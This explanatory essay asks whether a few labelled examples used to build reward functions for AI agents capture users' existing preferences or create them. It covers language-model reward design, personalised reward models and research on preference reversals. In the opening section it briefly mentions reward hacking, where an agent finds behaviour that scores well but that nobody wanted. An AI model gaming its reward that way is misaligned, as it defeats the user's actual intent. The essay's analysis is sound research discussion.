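# Do a Few Examples Capture What a User Wants, or Create It?

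## How an agent is rewarded from a few user examples

A few-shot specification describes what a user wants from an AI system through a few labelled examples, often with short explanations. It is mainly used in training. A language model scores an agent's behaviour against the examples, and the agent learns to behave in ways that score well, so the user never has to write the goal as a formula. However, the method assumes that the user has a goal for the examples to express. Experiments on judgement suggest that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so the examples may record a preference the user already had or one that being asked for examples helped create.

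### Rewards, and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that takes actions, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, which OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. The agent aims to maximize its total reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, heating a cold room brings more reward than heating a warm one, and the thermostat learns a sensible policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions). The rule that determines the rewards is called the reward function, and for a thermostat it can be written in one line of code.

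*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is about goals that nobody can write as a reward formula. Its first example is an agent that negotiates a salary. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want the agent to be stubborn, while a new hire who hopes to get on well with the company may want it to be versatile. There is no obvious formula for "versatile", and writing one anyway invites reward hacking, where the agent finds behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

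The usual way round this is to learn the reward from people's judgements. A reward model is a model that predicts which behaviour or answer a person would prefer. Most reward models learn from comparisons, through a formula from 1952 known as the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

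An option that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance of being picked, and one that leads by three points has about a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. The score then serves as a proxy reward in place of the user's own judgement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the premise that raising a good proxy should also raise the true reward, which nobody managed to specify.

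The classic recipe that Lambert describes trains a reward model on comparisons for about 100,000 prompts. No single user can supply that many, and a model trained on everyone's choices will not suit someone with unusual wishes.

A few examples are appealing partly because people find it much easier to judge an answer than to produce one. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves. Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without retraining, which is called in-context learning. Given a handful of cases that a user has marked "yes" or "no", a model can mark the next case itself. Kwon and colleagues add that the model's training text gives it commonsense expectations about human behaviour, which can fill in what the examples leave out.

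### One split of ten dollars

The simplest experiment uses the Ultimatum Game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, say $10. If the other player, the responder, accepts, both get their shares. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. The agent plays the responder on a user's behalf.

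Take a user who wants the agent to refuse anything under 30 percent, which here means under $3. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a user might struggle to name an exact cut-off (their figure is 32.4 percent) and yet have no trouble saying which splits would be acceptable. So she labels examples. Her labels become one part of a four-part prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Who supplies it | In the Ultimatum Game |
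|---|---|---|
| Task description | The designers | Two players divide $10; a rejection leaves both with nothing |
| User's examples | The user, before training | The proposer keeps $9.78 and offers $0.22; the responder rejects. Desirable? Yes, because $0.22 is less than $3 |
| Episode outcome | A program, afresh for each game | The proposer keeps $9.21 and offers $0.79; the responder rejects |
| Question | The designers | Is the outcome desirable? |

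Note that the label concerns the responder's action and not the offer. Rejecting $0.22 earns a "yes". Rejecting $5.79 would earn a "no".

Training then goes round a loop:

1. The game produces a split and the agent accepts or rejects it. Suppose that the offer is $0.79 and the agent rejects.
2. A small program turns this outcome into a sentence and puts it into the prompt.
3. The language model answers the question. Kwon and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 at temperature 0, a setting at which the model gives its most probable answer. With the example above in the prompt, it should work out that $0.79 is less than $3 and answer "yes".
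4. A second program searches the answer for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0. That number is the reward. In the rare case where the answer contains neither word, training skips the episode.
5. The agent adjusts its weights and plays again.

For the last step, the experiment used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The game ends after one move, so there are no later rewards to add. Over 10,000 training steps, the estimate for "reject $0.79" moves towards 1, the estimate for "accept $0.79" should move towards 0, and the agent comes to choose the action with the higher estimate.

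If ρ₁ to ρ₄ are the four parts of the prompt and g is the program that reads off the answer, the whole reward function is

reward = g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄)),

where the plus signs join pieces of text. Only ρ₃, the outcome of the latest game, changes during training. The user's part, ρ₂, stays as it was on the day she wrote it. She specifies the prompt once, before training starts, and has no further say. In the Ultimatum Game the loop was tighter still. Queries to GPT-3 were expensive, so the researchers collected its answers on 50 splits in one batch, saved them, and drew the rewards from the saved file. Ten labels (or a single one) became 50 verdicts, and those 50 verdicts steered 10,000 steps of training. If the user would have labelled a split differently the next morning, or after watching the agent play, nothing in this loop would register it.

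The labels alone don't fully determine the user's cut-off. Kwon and colleagues tried two versions, one with ten labelled splits and no explanations, the other with one labelled split and an explanation. On its own, a "yes" to rejecting $0.22 fits every cut-off above $0.22, so the one-example version relies on the explanation, which comes close to stating the rule. Ten labels narrow the range of possible cut-offs but still leave a gap. If ten offers fall at random between $0 and $10, the nearest offers below and above $3 are about $1.80 apart on average. The user has given no instruction for offers inside that gap, so the language model decides.

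The designers' wording also adds a motive. The prompt defines a desirable outcome as "one where P2 punishes P1's selfish behavior", where P2 is the responder. A user might instead refuse low offers out of pride or to look like a tough bargainer, but the prompt describes these refusals as punishment too.

### How the method has developed

Kwon and colleagues' reward is a yes or no, and before any examples are given, it depends on what the language model assumes about people in general. Much of the later work concerns personalised reward models, which give graded scores and can score the same answer differently for different users. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) sort these models into three families in *PerSPL*. Some feed information about the user into a shared model, some give each user their own small set of parameters, and some train a starting point that adapts quickly to a few examples.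 In one of their tests, which used real users' comparisons of chatbot answers, the models had only 12 labelled pairs from each new user.

The variant that most closely follows the 2023 prompt puts a new user's past comparisons directly into the reward model's context. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, describe this as the most common approach. The user no longer explains anything or marks outcomes as desirable, and the model infers her preferences from the answers she has picked over others.

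Another change is in the prior, which is what a model assumes about a user before seeing that user's examples. Several newer systems learn it from other users. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), the system first treats a new user as an equal blend of all earlier users. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the earlier users whom the new user most resembles, and it picks the next question to learn as much as possible about that resemblance. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) also start each new user from a prior learned on completed sessions. They are unusually explicit in assuming that each user has a hidden list of weights on the features of an answer, that these weights stay fixed for the whole session, and that each choice is a noisy reading of them.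 Fixed weights are a safe assumption in their tutoring benchmark, where language models play students from written profiles that don't change during a session, but the assumption may not hold for people.

Newer work also lets the user give feedback more than once. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a model against a prompted model's scores until an expert's scores of its outputs stop improving. They then collect new written feedback, update the scoring model and resume training. Their "expert" was a stronger language model, and the tasks were writing short stories and planning research experiments. A good story is much harder to specify than a cut-off on a $10 split, and putting five graded examples in a single prompt was largely ineffective on both tasks.

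### Capture and manufacture

All these systems produce a reward function that represents a user. Whether the user already wanted what it rewards is a separate question, and answering it requires testable definitions.

A specification *captures* a preference if the preference existed before the user was asked and would show up under other reasonable ways of asking. A specification is *manufactured* to the extent that its content depends on features of the question, or on guesses by the model, that the user would call irrelevant. Preferences can't be observed directly, so in practice the test is to vary how the user is asked and see whether her answers change. A researcher can show the Ultimatum user the same splits a week later or in reverse order, describe them by what the proposer keeps instead of what the responder gets, or ask her to name a minimum instead of labelling cases. If her cut-off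 is $3 each time, that is good evidence of capture. If it is $2 when the first split on the list offers $0.22, and $4 when the first split offers $4.50, the order of the list has partly determined the specification.

The clause about what the user would call irrelevant is important because she may want a different cut-off when the pot is $1,000 or when the proposer is a friend. If she does, the specification should change with those facts.

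Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose similar criteria for judging whether the ratings used to train language models reflect genuine preferences. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, to predict what the person actually chooses, and to fit with related attitudes. They contrast it with a constructed preference, which a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment, and with a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion. They treat these as regions of a spectrum, and they do not take every inconsistency as a sign that a preference is not genuine. Someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and training on that can be defensible.

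Some cases are neither capture nor manufacture. A user who has never thought about splitting $10 might work out a view on the spot and arrive at $3 however the question was worded. Her preference did not exist beforehand, so the examples did not capture it, but it does not depend on anything irrelevant either. A single specification can also be mixed, because the same user may have a firm view about $0.22 and no settled view about $2.80.

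Asking for examples can create a preference instead of capturing one, either when the user answers or when the model interprets those answers. The two problems have different remedies. Researchers can test the user's answers by asking again in another way with the same model, and test the model's interpretation by changing the model or its prompt while keeping the answers the same.

In the Ultimatum Game, a model can misread a user's rule even when the answers are consistent. On a $10 pot, "reject anything under $3" and "reject anything under 30 percent" produce identical labels for every possible split. On a $100 pot, an offer of $20 is acceptable under the first rule but not the second. If all the user's examples used a $10 pot, they don't show which rule she meant, and the agent will follow whichever one the model settled on. Wang and colleagues found a clearer failure in reward models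 that take past comparisons as context. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes, about 86 percent of the models' initially correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the history, since their accuracy in training was far higher with it than without it, but mostly not the part that recorded what the user preferred.

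Kwon and colleagues' experiments almost entirely test how well the model interprets the examples. The Ultimatum Game experiment had no human user. The researchers needed known right answers to measure accuracy, so they generated the labels from rules, such as rejecting any offer under 30 percent or anything but an even split. A rule gives an offer the same label every time, regardless of the order in which offers appear. Only a pilot study on a longer negotiation game involved real people. Each of the ten participants chose a negotiating style, picked three examples from a list of ten sample negotiations, and gave each example a yes-or-no label and a short explanation.

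Some people think a few examples can capture what a user wants. In their view, people already have preferences that they can recognise more easily than state, and a few labels are enough to recover them when combined with what a language model has learned about people. Others think the process creates the preferences, because users have no settled preference on many of the questions an agent will face. The labels then reflect how the question was asked, and the model makes up the rest.

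## The case that a few examples recover preferences users already have

People who think a few examples can capture a preference allow for some error in users' answers. In their view, a user's labels can vary a little while the preference behind them stays the same, as a bathroom scale can give slightly different readings for the same weight.

### A stable preference plus error

Economists express this idea with a random-utility model. Suppose that option A is worth r(A) to a user, that option B is worth r(B), and that these values don't change. Each time she compares the options, she misjudges both values a little:

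u(A) = r(A) + ε(A) and u(B) = r(B) + ε(B),

where each ε is a fresh random error. She picks A whenever u(A) is larger than u(B), which happens when r(A) − r(B) is larger than ε(B) − ε(A). If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that she picks A follows the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models. As a description of people, the formula implies that someone with a perfectly stable preference will still give inconsistent answers, mostly on close calls.

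Suppose the Ultimatum Game user with a $3 cut-off prefers rejecting $0.22 to accepting it by five points, but prefers rejecting $2.80 by only 0.2. She will reject $0.22 about 99 percent of the time and $2.80 about 55 percent of the time. If a researcher asks again a week later, she will almost always repeat her answer about $0.22, but will repeat her answer about $2.80 only about half the time. Her cut-off hasn't moved, so inconsistent answers near $3 are weak evidence that she never had one.

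Independent errors also tend to cancel out. A user with a one-point preference for A picks it 73 percent of the time. If she makes the comparison three times, A wins the majority about 82 percent of the time, and if she makes it eleven times, about 95 percent. A few-shot specification benefits less from this, because one careless label out of three is a third of the evidence. Letting users choose clear cases, as participants could in the pilot study by Kwon and colleagues, helps because errors are rare in such cases.

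Fitting the formula to someone's choices doesn't test whether she has stable values, since it will produce scores for any set of choices. It also measures those scores in units of error, so a one-point lead may be a weak preference with small errors or a strong one with large errors. The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. If the wording of a question pushes every answer the same way, asking it eleven times repeats the same error. Preference reversals, where people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, are hard to explain as independent errors.

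### Preferences that take practice to find

The economist Charles Plott explained systematic mistakes with the discovered preference hypothesis, which he set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises it as the claim that each person has coherent preferences, which her decisions don't necessarily reveal. According to Ferreira and Gravel in *Revealing preference discovery*, the hypothesis predicts that people choose inconsistently when a task is new to them and discover stable preferences with enough practice.

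Practice can teach a person how the task works as well as what she likes. A newcomer to the Ultimatum Game might already approve of rejecting a $0.22 offer but mistakenly label the rejection "no" because the offer was bad, forgetting that she is judging the responder's action.

Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, consider what that hypothesis means for surveys that ask people how much they would pay for a public good, such as a cleaner river. Governments use these surveys to set policy, but experiments have found many anomalies in how people state preferences. On the interpretation they discuss, the anomalies are errors in what people state and don't contradict the standard theory of preferences. A better procedure could then reduce the errors and get closer to what people want.

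Ferreira and Gravel describe the evidence for the hypothesis as mixed, but list several experiments in which people's choices became more rational with experience. One of these, by van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), used the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. The violations became less common when people repeated the choices and received feedback, but not when they only repeated the choices.

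That finding is a problem for the simplest few-shot specifications, where the user sees no consequences of her labels until the agent has finished learning. The discovered preference hypothesis better supports systems that let her watch the agent and then revise her labels. Even then, more consistent answers would not prove that she had discovered a preference, because practice might have taught her a simple rule she didn't hold before. Sugden recounts that Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist whose work with Amos Tversky documented many of the anomalies, rejected Plott's argument.

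Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher at Stanford, defended lasting preferences on different grounds in 2008. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his article, he argued that researchers had overstated how far people construct their preferences, often by using methods that made such effects as likely as possible. He also argued that *inherent preferences*, lasting dispositions to like or dislike certain things, are common and important. The context of a choice doesn't determine these preferences, and they can lie dormant for a long time. For example, someone may be disposed to love a kind of music that nobody has written yet.

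Simonson expected inherent preferences to matter most when people experience something instead of choosing it from a description. A shopper may order a medium pillow because it comes between soft and firm on the list, but after a night on it she knows whether it suits her. If Simonson is right, the form of the examples matters a great deal. Reading a complete negotiation is closer to experience than naming a negotiating style, though it is still less direct than having an agent negotiate your own salary.

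Simonson later studied genetic influences on consumer choice, and his business school described the work as a further step towards showing how influential inherent preferences are (Stanford GSB, 2010). But he cautioned that nobody is born with a gene for jazz or for buying a Prius. An inherited tendency would exist before anyone asked about it, but it would be too general to settle whether an agent should reject $2.80.

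*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that his notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that constructed preferences can be stable. A person who constructs her answer from the same considerations each time will keep giving the same answer. The reply adds that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience as well as what they expect to enjoy. The shopper's judgment of the pillow might therefore depend on context too.

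### Why a few labels could be enough

Even if users have stable preferences, three or ten labels seem like very little information. A yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of possible goals, so n labels can separate at most 2ⁿ of them. Three labels can separate only eight possibilities, but finding a cut-off to the nearest cent on a $10 pot means choosing among about 1,000, which takes at least ten perfectly chosen labels.

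The case for few-shot specifications is that the goals people really have form a much shorter list. Kwon and colleagues drew on earlier research into how people behave when they chose goals for the Ultimatum Game. Suppose that every user has one of three of those goals. On a $10 pot, two labels are enough to tell which one it is:

| User's goal | Offer of $4 | Offer of $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anything under 30 percent | Accept | Accept |
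| Refuse anything under 60 percent | Reject | Accept |
| Refuse anything except an even split | Reject | Reject |

A language model can supply the list from its commonsense expectations about people. Bayes' rule shows how these combine with the labels:

P(goal given labels) ∝ P(goal) × P(labels given goal).

The first term on the right is the prior. It gives most conceivable goals almost no probability, and the labels then determine which of the remaining few are most probable. The formula describes what in-context learning has to achieve for the method to work, although a language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.

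The shortcut fails if the user's goal isn't on the list. A user who refuses anything under 45 percent would reject $4 and accept $7, and so would a user who refuses anything under 60 percent. An agent trained on those two labels would turn down an even split on the first user's behalf, although she would have accepted it.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, build the assumption that people's goals follow patterns into a reward model. For a user u, it gives answer y to prompt x the score

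r(u, x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are scoring functions that all users share, and w₁ and w₂ are the user's own weights. Training on earlier users finds good starting weights, and a new user's examples adjust them in one or a few small steps. Everything personal about the reward function is therefore in two numbers. Adding more scoring functions brought no noticeable improvement. That is what one would expect if tastes vary in only a few ways, but it would also happen if the data contained too little about each user to support finer distinctions.

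### What Kwon and colleagues' agents learned

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a language model's knowledge can make up for a shortage of data. In two of their three tasks, they compared the language model with a supervised baseline, a conventional model trained only on the same labelled examples.

The first task was the Ultimatum Game. In the second, Deal or No Deal, an agent called Alice negotiated with a partner called Bob over books, hats and balls. Alice had to learn one of four styles from three labelled negotiations with short explanations. The third task used small matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player makes a single choice. The prompt for these games contained no examples but named a well-known goal, such as equal rewards for both players. The baseline was the same language model without a stated goal.

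The researchers measured how often the rewards were correct during training and how often the trained agent then behaved correctly:

| Task | Comparison | Correct rewards: language model | Correct rewards: comparison | Correct agent behaviour: language model | Correct agent behaviour: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | Supervised baseline | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% |
| Deal or No Deal | Supervised baseline | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% |
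| Matrix games | No stated goal | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% |

In the Ultimatum Game, the language model had no real advantage over the supervised model when both received ten labels. With only one label, the language model did better, mostly because it could also read the explanation, while the supervised model accepted only numbers. Without the explanation, the language model's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 percent on average.

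Deal or No Deal is better evidence that prior knowledge can replace data. The language model was given three labelled negotiations, and the supervised model needed hundreds more to match its accuracy. The language model also stayed ahead when the researchers varied the prompt for one of the styles. Agents trained on its rewards behaved correctly almost as often as agents trained on the true goal, which did so 84 percent of the time.

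The matrix games show how much information a model can have about a goal before it gets any examples. The agents in these games did better than the rewards they learned from because several outcomes can satisfy the same goal, and an agent needs to find only one.

As in the Ultimatum Game, the researchers wrote the goals for the other two tasks. In Deal or No Deal, "competitive" meant that Alice finished with more points than Bob, and "stubborn" meant that she kept making the same proposal. The language model wasn't shown these definitions and had to infer them from the examples. This is good evidence that a model can recover a fixed goal from a few labels, but it can't show that users have fixed goals, because the researchers supplied the goals.

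In the pilot study, the ten real users chose their negotiating styles without knowing how the researchers had defined them. They could also invent a style, and the final choices included "polite" and "ambitious" as well as "stubborn". Each user labelled three examples, which had to include at least one that showed the style and one that didn't.

Kwon and colleagues trained two agents for each person, one on the person's own labels and the other on the same examples with every yes/no label flipped. Both agents then took part in ten test negotiations, and the person rated how well each matched the chosen style from 1 to 5. The agents trained on the real labels averaged 3.72, and those trained on the flipped labels averaged 1.56.

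The two agents differed only in the labels, so this gap shows that they followed the labels. This matters because Wang and colleagues later found reward models whose predictions mostly stayed the same after a similar swap.

The flipped labels can't show whether the preference existed before the study. The researchers asked everyone to choose a style, so a person who had never thought about negotiating styles still had to name one. She could choose "competitive" on a whim, label three negotiations accordingly and then rate two agents on how competitive they were. Her ratings would show the same gap as those of someone who has always liked hard bargaining.

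Kwon and colleagues could have helped to tell these people apart by asking participants to label the negotiations again on another day, or by training a second agent on a different set of examples from the same person, but they did neither. The agent trained on flipped labels was also easy to beat. An agent trained on only the name of the style would have been a harder comparison, since a language model's training already covers a good deal of what "stubborn" means.

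### Predicting answers that users have not yet given

A specification that captures a preference should predict how the user will judge new cases. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, using GPT-4 and 388 participants. Each participant had five minutes to convey their preferences about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, or what a valid email address looks like.

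Some participants wrote a description of their preferences, and some labelled articles from an existing collection. The others labelled cases that GPT-4 invented, answered its yes-or-no questions or answered its open-ended ones. Afterwards, the participants and GPT-4 separately judged a set of new cases. GPT-4's score was the probability it had given to the participant's actual answer. If it put the probability of "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant answered "yes" and 0.2 when the answer was "no".

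Participants disagreed with one another, so information about each person could improve GPT-4's predictions. The average question divided them about as much as one with a 77–23 split. When GPT-4 generated questions for participants to answer, its predictions on all three subjects were better than those made without any information about the participant. The improvement was statistically significant for articles and for stealing bread. For email addresses, the improvement was significant only when participants instead labelled invented cases, the method closest to a few-shot specification. For articles, however, GPT-4's questions improved predictions significantly more than labels on existing articles did.

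Written descriptions of email addresses slightly worsened GPT-4's predictions, although that may have been noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". On the capture view, the participant had been willing to accept ".edu" all along and forgot to mention it. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Those who had described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. Li and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the email case that people may not have a clear and complete understanding of their own preferences.

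Because the whole experiment took place in one session, a preference formed in the first five minutes could easily have lasted until the test, although Li and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-4's questions had shifted people's answers. Participants could also reread their earlier answers while judging the new cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with those answers, but couldn't check whether they did.

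More recent studies test personalised reward models on users who were not in the training data. Cai and colleagues used two collections of real choices: PRISM, where people compared chatbot answers, and Reddit TLDR, where they compared summaries of posts. The reward model was given some of a new user's choices and then predicted others, a task on which guessing would score 50 percent.

| Dataset | Examples from each new user | Accuracy without personalisation | Accuracy with personalisation |
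|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 training pairs per earlier user | 50 pairs | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 training pairs per earlier user | 50 pairs | 68.2% | 69.8% |

Most of this accuracy comes from tastes that users share. On PRISM, a model that treated everyone alike already beat guessing by 14.2 points, and the new user's own examples added only one point. Some of that point may come from a newer base model, since the personalised version scored 64.9 percent with an older base model.

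Cai and colleagues also varied the number of examples from each new user. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples for every method they tested, which suggests the examples contain information about the person. But for the tenth of PRISM users whom the model predicted least accurately, it was right only about 38 percent of the time. Chance probably explains part of that low figure, because each user had only a few test conversations.

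Under the random-utility model, these modest scores may be better than they look. If people make errors when they choose, even a model that knew their values exactly would sometimes predict the wrong answer. If the better option led by one point in every pair, that model would be 73 percent accurate, and a score of 65 percent would look much more respectable. The real ceiling could be higher or lower, and researchers would need to ask the same users the same questions again to find it. Cai and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly provide static snapshots of people's preferences. Their own method assumes that a user's preferences stay fixed while the model adapts.

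Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, avoided the problem of noisy choices by starting from written criteria. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that a good answer for that user should cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. Human raters rated both kinds of answer highly for general quality, but on the user's own criteria, the answers that covered the points averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

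The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the answers, and it picked the right one 75.94 percent of the time in its best subject area. This score doesn't measure learning from users, because the models received no information about them. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models did better than chance because personal criteria partly overlap with what most people want.

When the researchers added up to ten relevant items from the user's history, the reward models' accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely criteria. With this list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no history. So the history contained usable information about what people wanted, but the reward models couldn't extract it without help. The benchmark's "right" answers came from written criteria rather than users' choices,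 so it doesn't show whether the users would have picked them.

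## The case that preferences are built when people are asked

The random-utility model explains inconsistent answers as errors in expressing a stable preference. Many psychologists think people have no stable preference on a large class of questions. In their view, a person has general values, such as wanting money, disliking risk or caring about fairness, and knows several ways of comparing options. When asked to choose, she works out an answer using one of these methods. A different question can lead her to compare the same options differently and reach a different answer.

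In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews the research behind this view. He opens with a joke from Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's view, which applied to preferences means that people build them when asked.

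Slovic draws on John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who described people as adaptive decision makers with no master list of ranked options to read from. Such people may start from a number and adjust it, go by the attribute that matters most to them, ignore whatever the options have in common, or think up extra reasons for one option until the choice feels easy. Their strategy depends on how complex the task is, how much time they have and what form their answer must take. Slovic applies this account to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, and not to basic tastes such as a dislike of vinegar.

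The main test of the account is *procedure invariance*, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. Slovic compares it to weighing two objects. The same one comes out heavier whether they are put on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. If preferences were like weights, people would rank two options the same way whether they chose between them or priced each one.

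### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had the same or nearly the same average payoff. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest amount. The other was a long shot that could win much more. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had considered this pair:

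| | If he wins | If he loses | Average payoff | Lowest price at which he would sell (asked three times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A, the long shot | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | −150 points (25 in 36) | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B, the safer bet | 400 points (35 in 36) | −100 points (1 in 36) | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

The student chose Bet B all three times he was asked which bet he would rather play, yet he always wanted more money for Bet A. If his last prices are what the bets were worth to him, he valued A at 550 points and B at 400, and should have chosen A.

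Lichtenstein and Slovic describe how an experimenter could exploit such answers with a "money pump":

1. The experimenter sells the student Bet A for 550 points, his own valuation.
2. The student swaps Bet A for Bet B, because he would rather play B.
3. The experimenter buys Bet B back for 400 points, again at the student's own valuation.

The student is now 150 points poorer and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can start again.

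In their first experiment, 173 students made imaginary choices between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later, they priced each bet on its own. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of them (73 percent) put a higher price on the long shot. The students rated their preferences as fairly strong, and just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't, so they didn't seem to be choosing at random between bets they liked equally.

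Random mistakes can't explain this pattern. Across all the pairs, students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher 42.5 percent of the time, and made the opposite mismatch only 3.1 percent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each answer reflects a single underlying preference, with some chance of error. No error rates could reproduce the results, and the best-fitting version of the model would make the two mismatches equally common.

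The effect was weaker in a second experiment, where people said how much they would pay for a bet instead of how much they would sell it for. They chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher 27.1 percent of the time, and did the reverse 12.7 percent of the time.

In the third experiment, 14 students had every chance to be consistent. They received long individual instructions, played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, and heard their earlier answers before giving final ones. Eleven still reversed at least once. When the experimenter pointed out the conflict, six of the eleven changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after learning about the money pump. The other two refused and said that their original answers were how they truly felt. The nine who changed became consistent, but that doesn't show which of their conflicting answers was the real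 preference, if either was.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where the chips were worth 25 cents each. In one pair, each bet paid nine chips on average, and gamblers chose the two about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87 percent asked a higher price for the long shot. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that gamblers also reversed their preferences between bets that lost money on average.

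Economists were sceptical. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott (who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis) ran experiments that they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, whose presence might make people behave oddly. They offered special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, controlled for question order and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted.

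Slovic recounts how other economists tried harder to eliminate preference reversals. One team raised the payoffs. Another researcher put the money on a desk in front of the participants and increased the possible losses, which reduced the rate of reversals somewhat. Researchers eliminated the reversals in the 1990s, in experimental markets that combined repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency.

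### Why choosing and pricing disagree

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, someone pricing a bet she finds attractive starts with the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the chance of losing, but usually not by enough. The student's prices fit this account. He priced Bet B at 400 points, the most he could win on it, so he made no deduction. He priced Bet A far below the 1,600 he could win, but still well above its average payoff of 385.

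Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, and people seem to use different information. In the second experiment, which had 49 pairs of bets, people tended to set higher prices for long shots with bigger prizes, but the size of the prize had almost no relation to which bet they chose. Differences in the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. People chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34 percent of the time when it had the smaller one.

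In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman devised a way to find out which answers caused the inconsistency. They asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash that lay between the prices they had given the two bets. Suppose the student must choose between Bet A and 475 points. If he takes the points, he has overpriced Bet A, because he had said he wouldn't sell it for less than 550. But if he prefers A to 475 points and 475 points to B, having already chosen B over A, his choices form a cycle, and no ranking can fit them.

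Only 10 percent of the reversals involved circular choices. The other 90 percent came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and in nearly two-thirds of all cases people had overpriced the long shot. Most people's choices, taken by themselves, could come from a consistent ranking, which gives some support to the view that people have stable preferences. But Slovic warns against simply trusting choices and ignoring prices, because a bet is overpriced only relative to a choice, and choices have biases of their own.

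Researchers have proposed three mechanisms for these disagreements.

**Scale compatibility** means that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A prize in dollars converts directly into a price in dollars, while converting a probability takes more mental work. If this is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and colleagues confirmed this with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, which cut the rate of reversals from 41 to 24 percent.

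The mechanism also operates outside gambling. When people chose between $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years, 74 percent took the earlier payment. When they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75 percent valued the later one more.

The **prominence effect** is people's tendency to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people about two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Of those who saw all the figures, 67 percent chose the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive.

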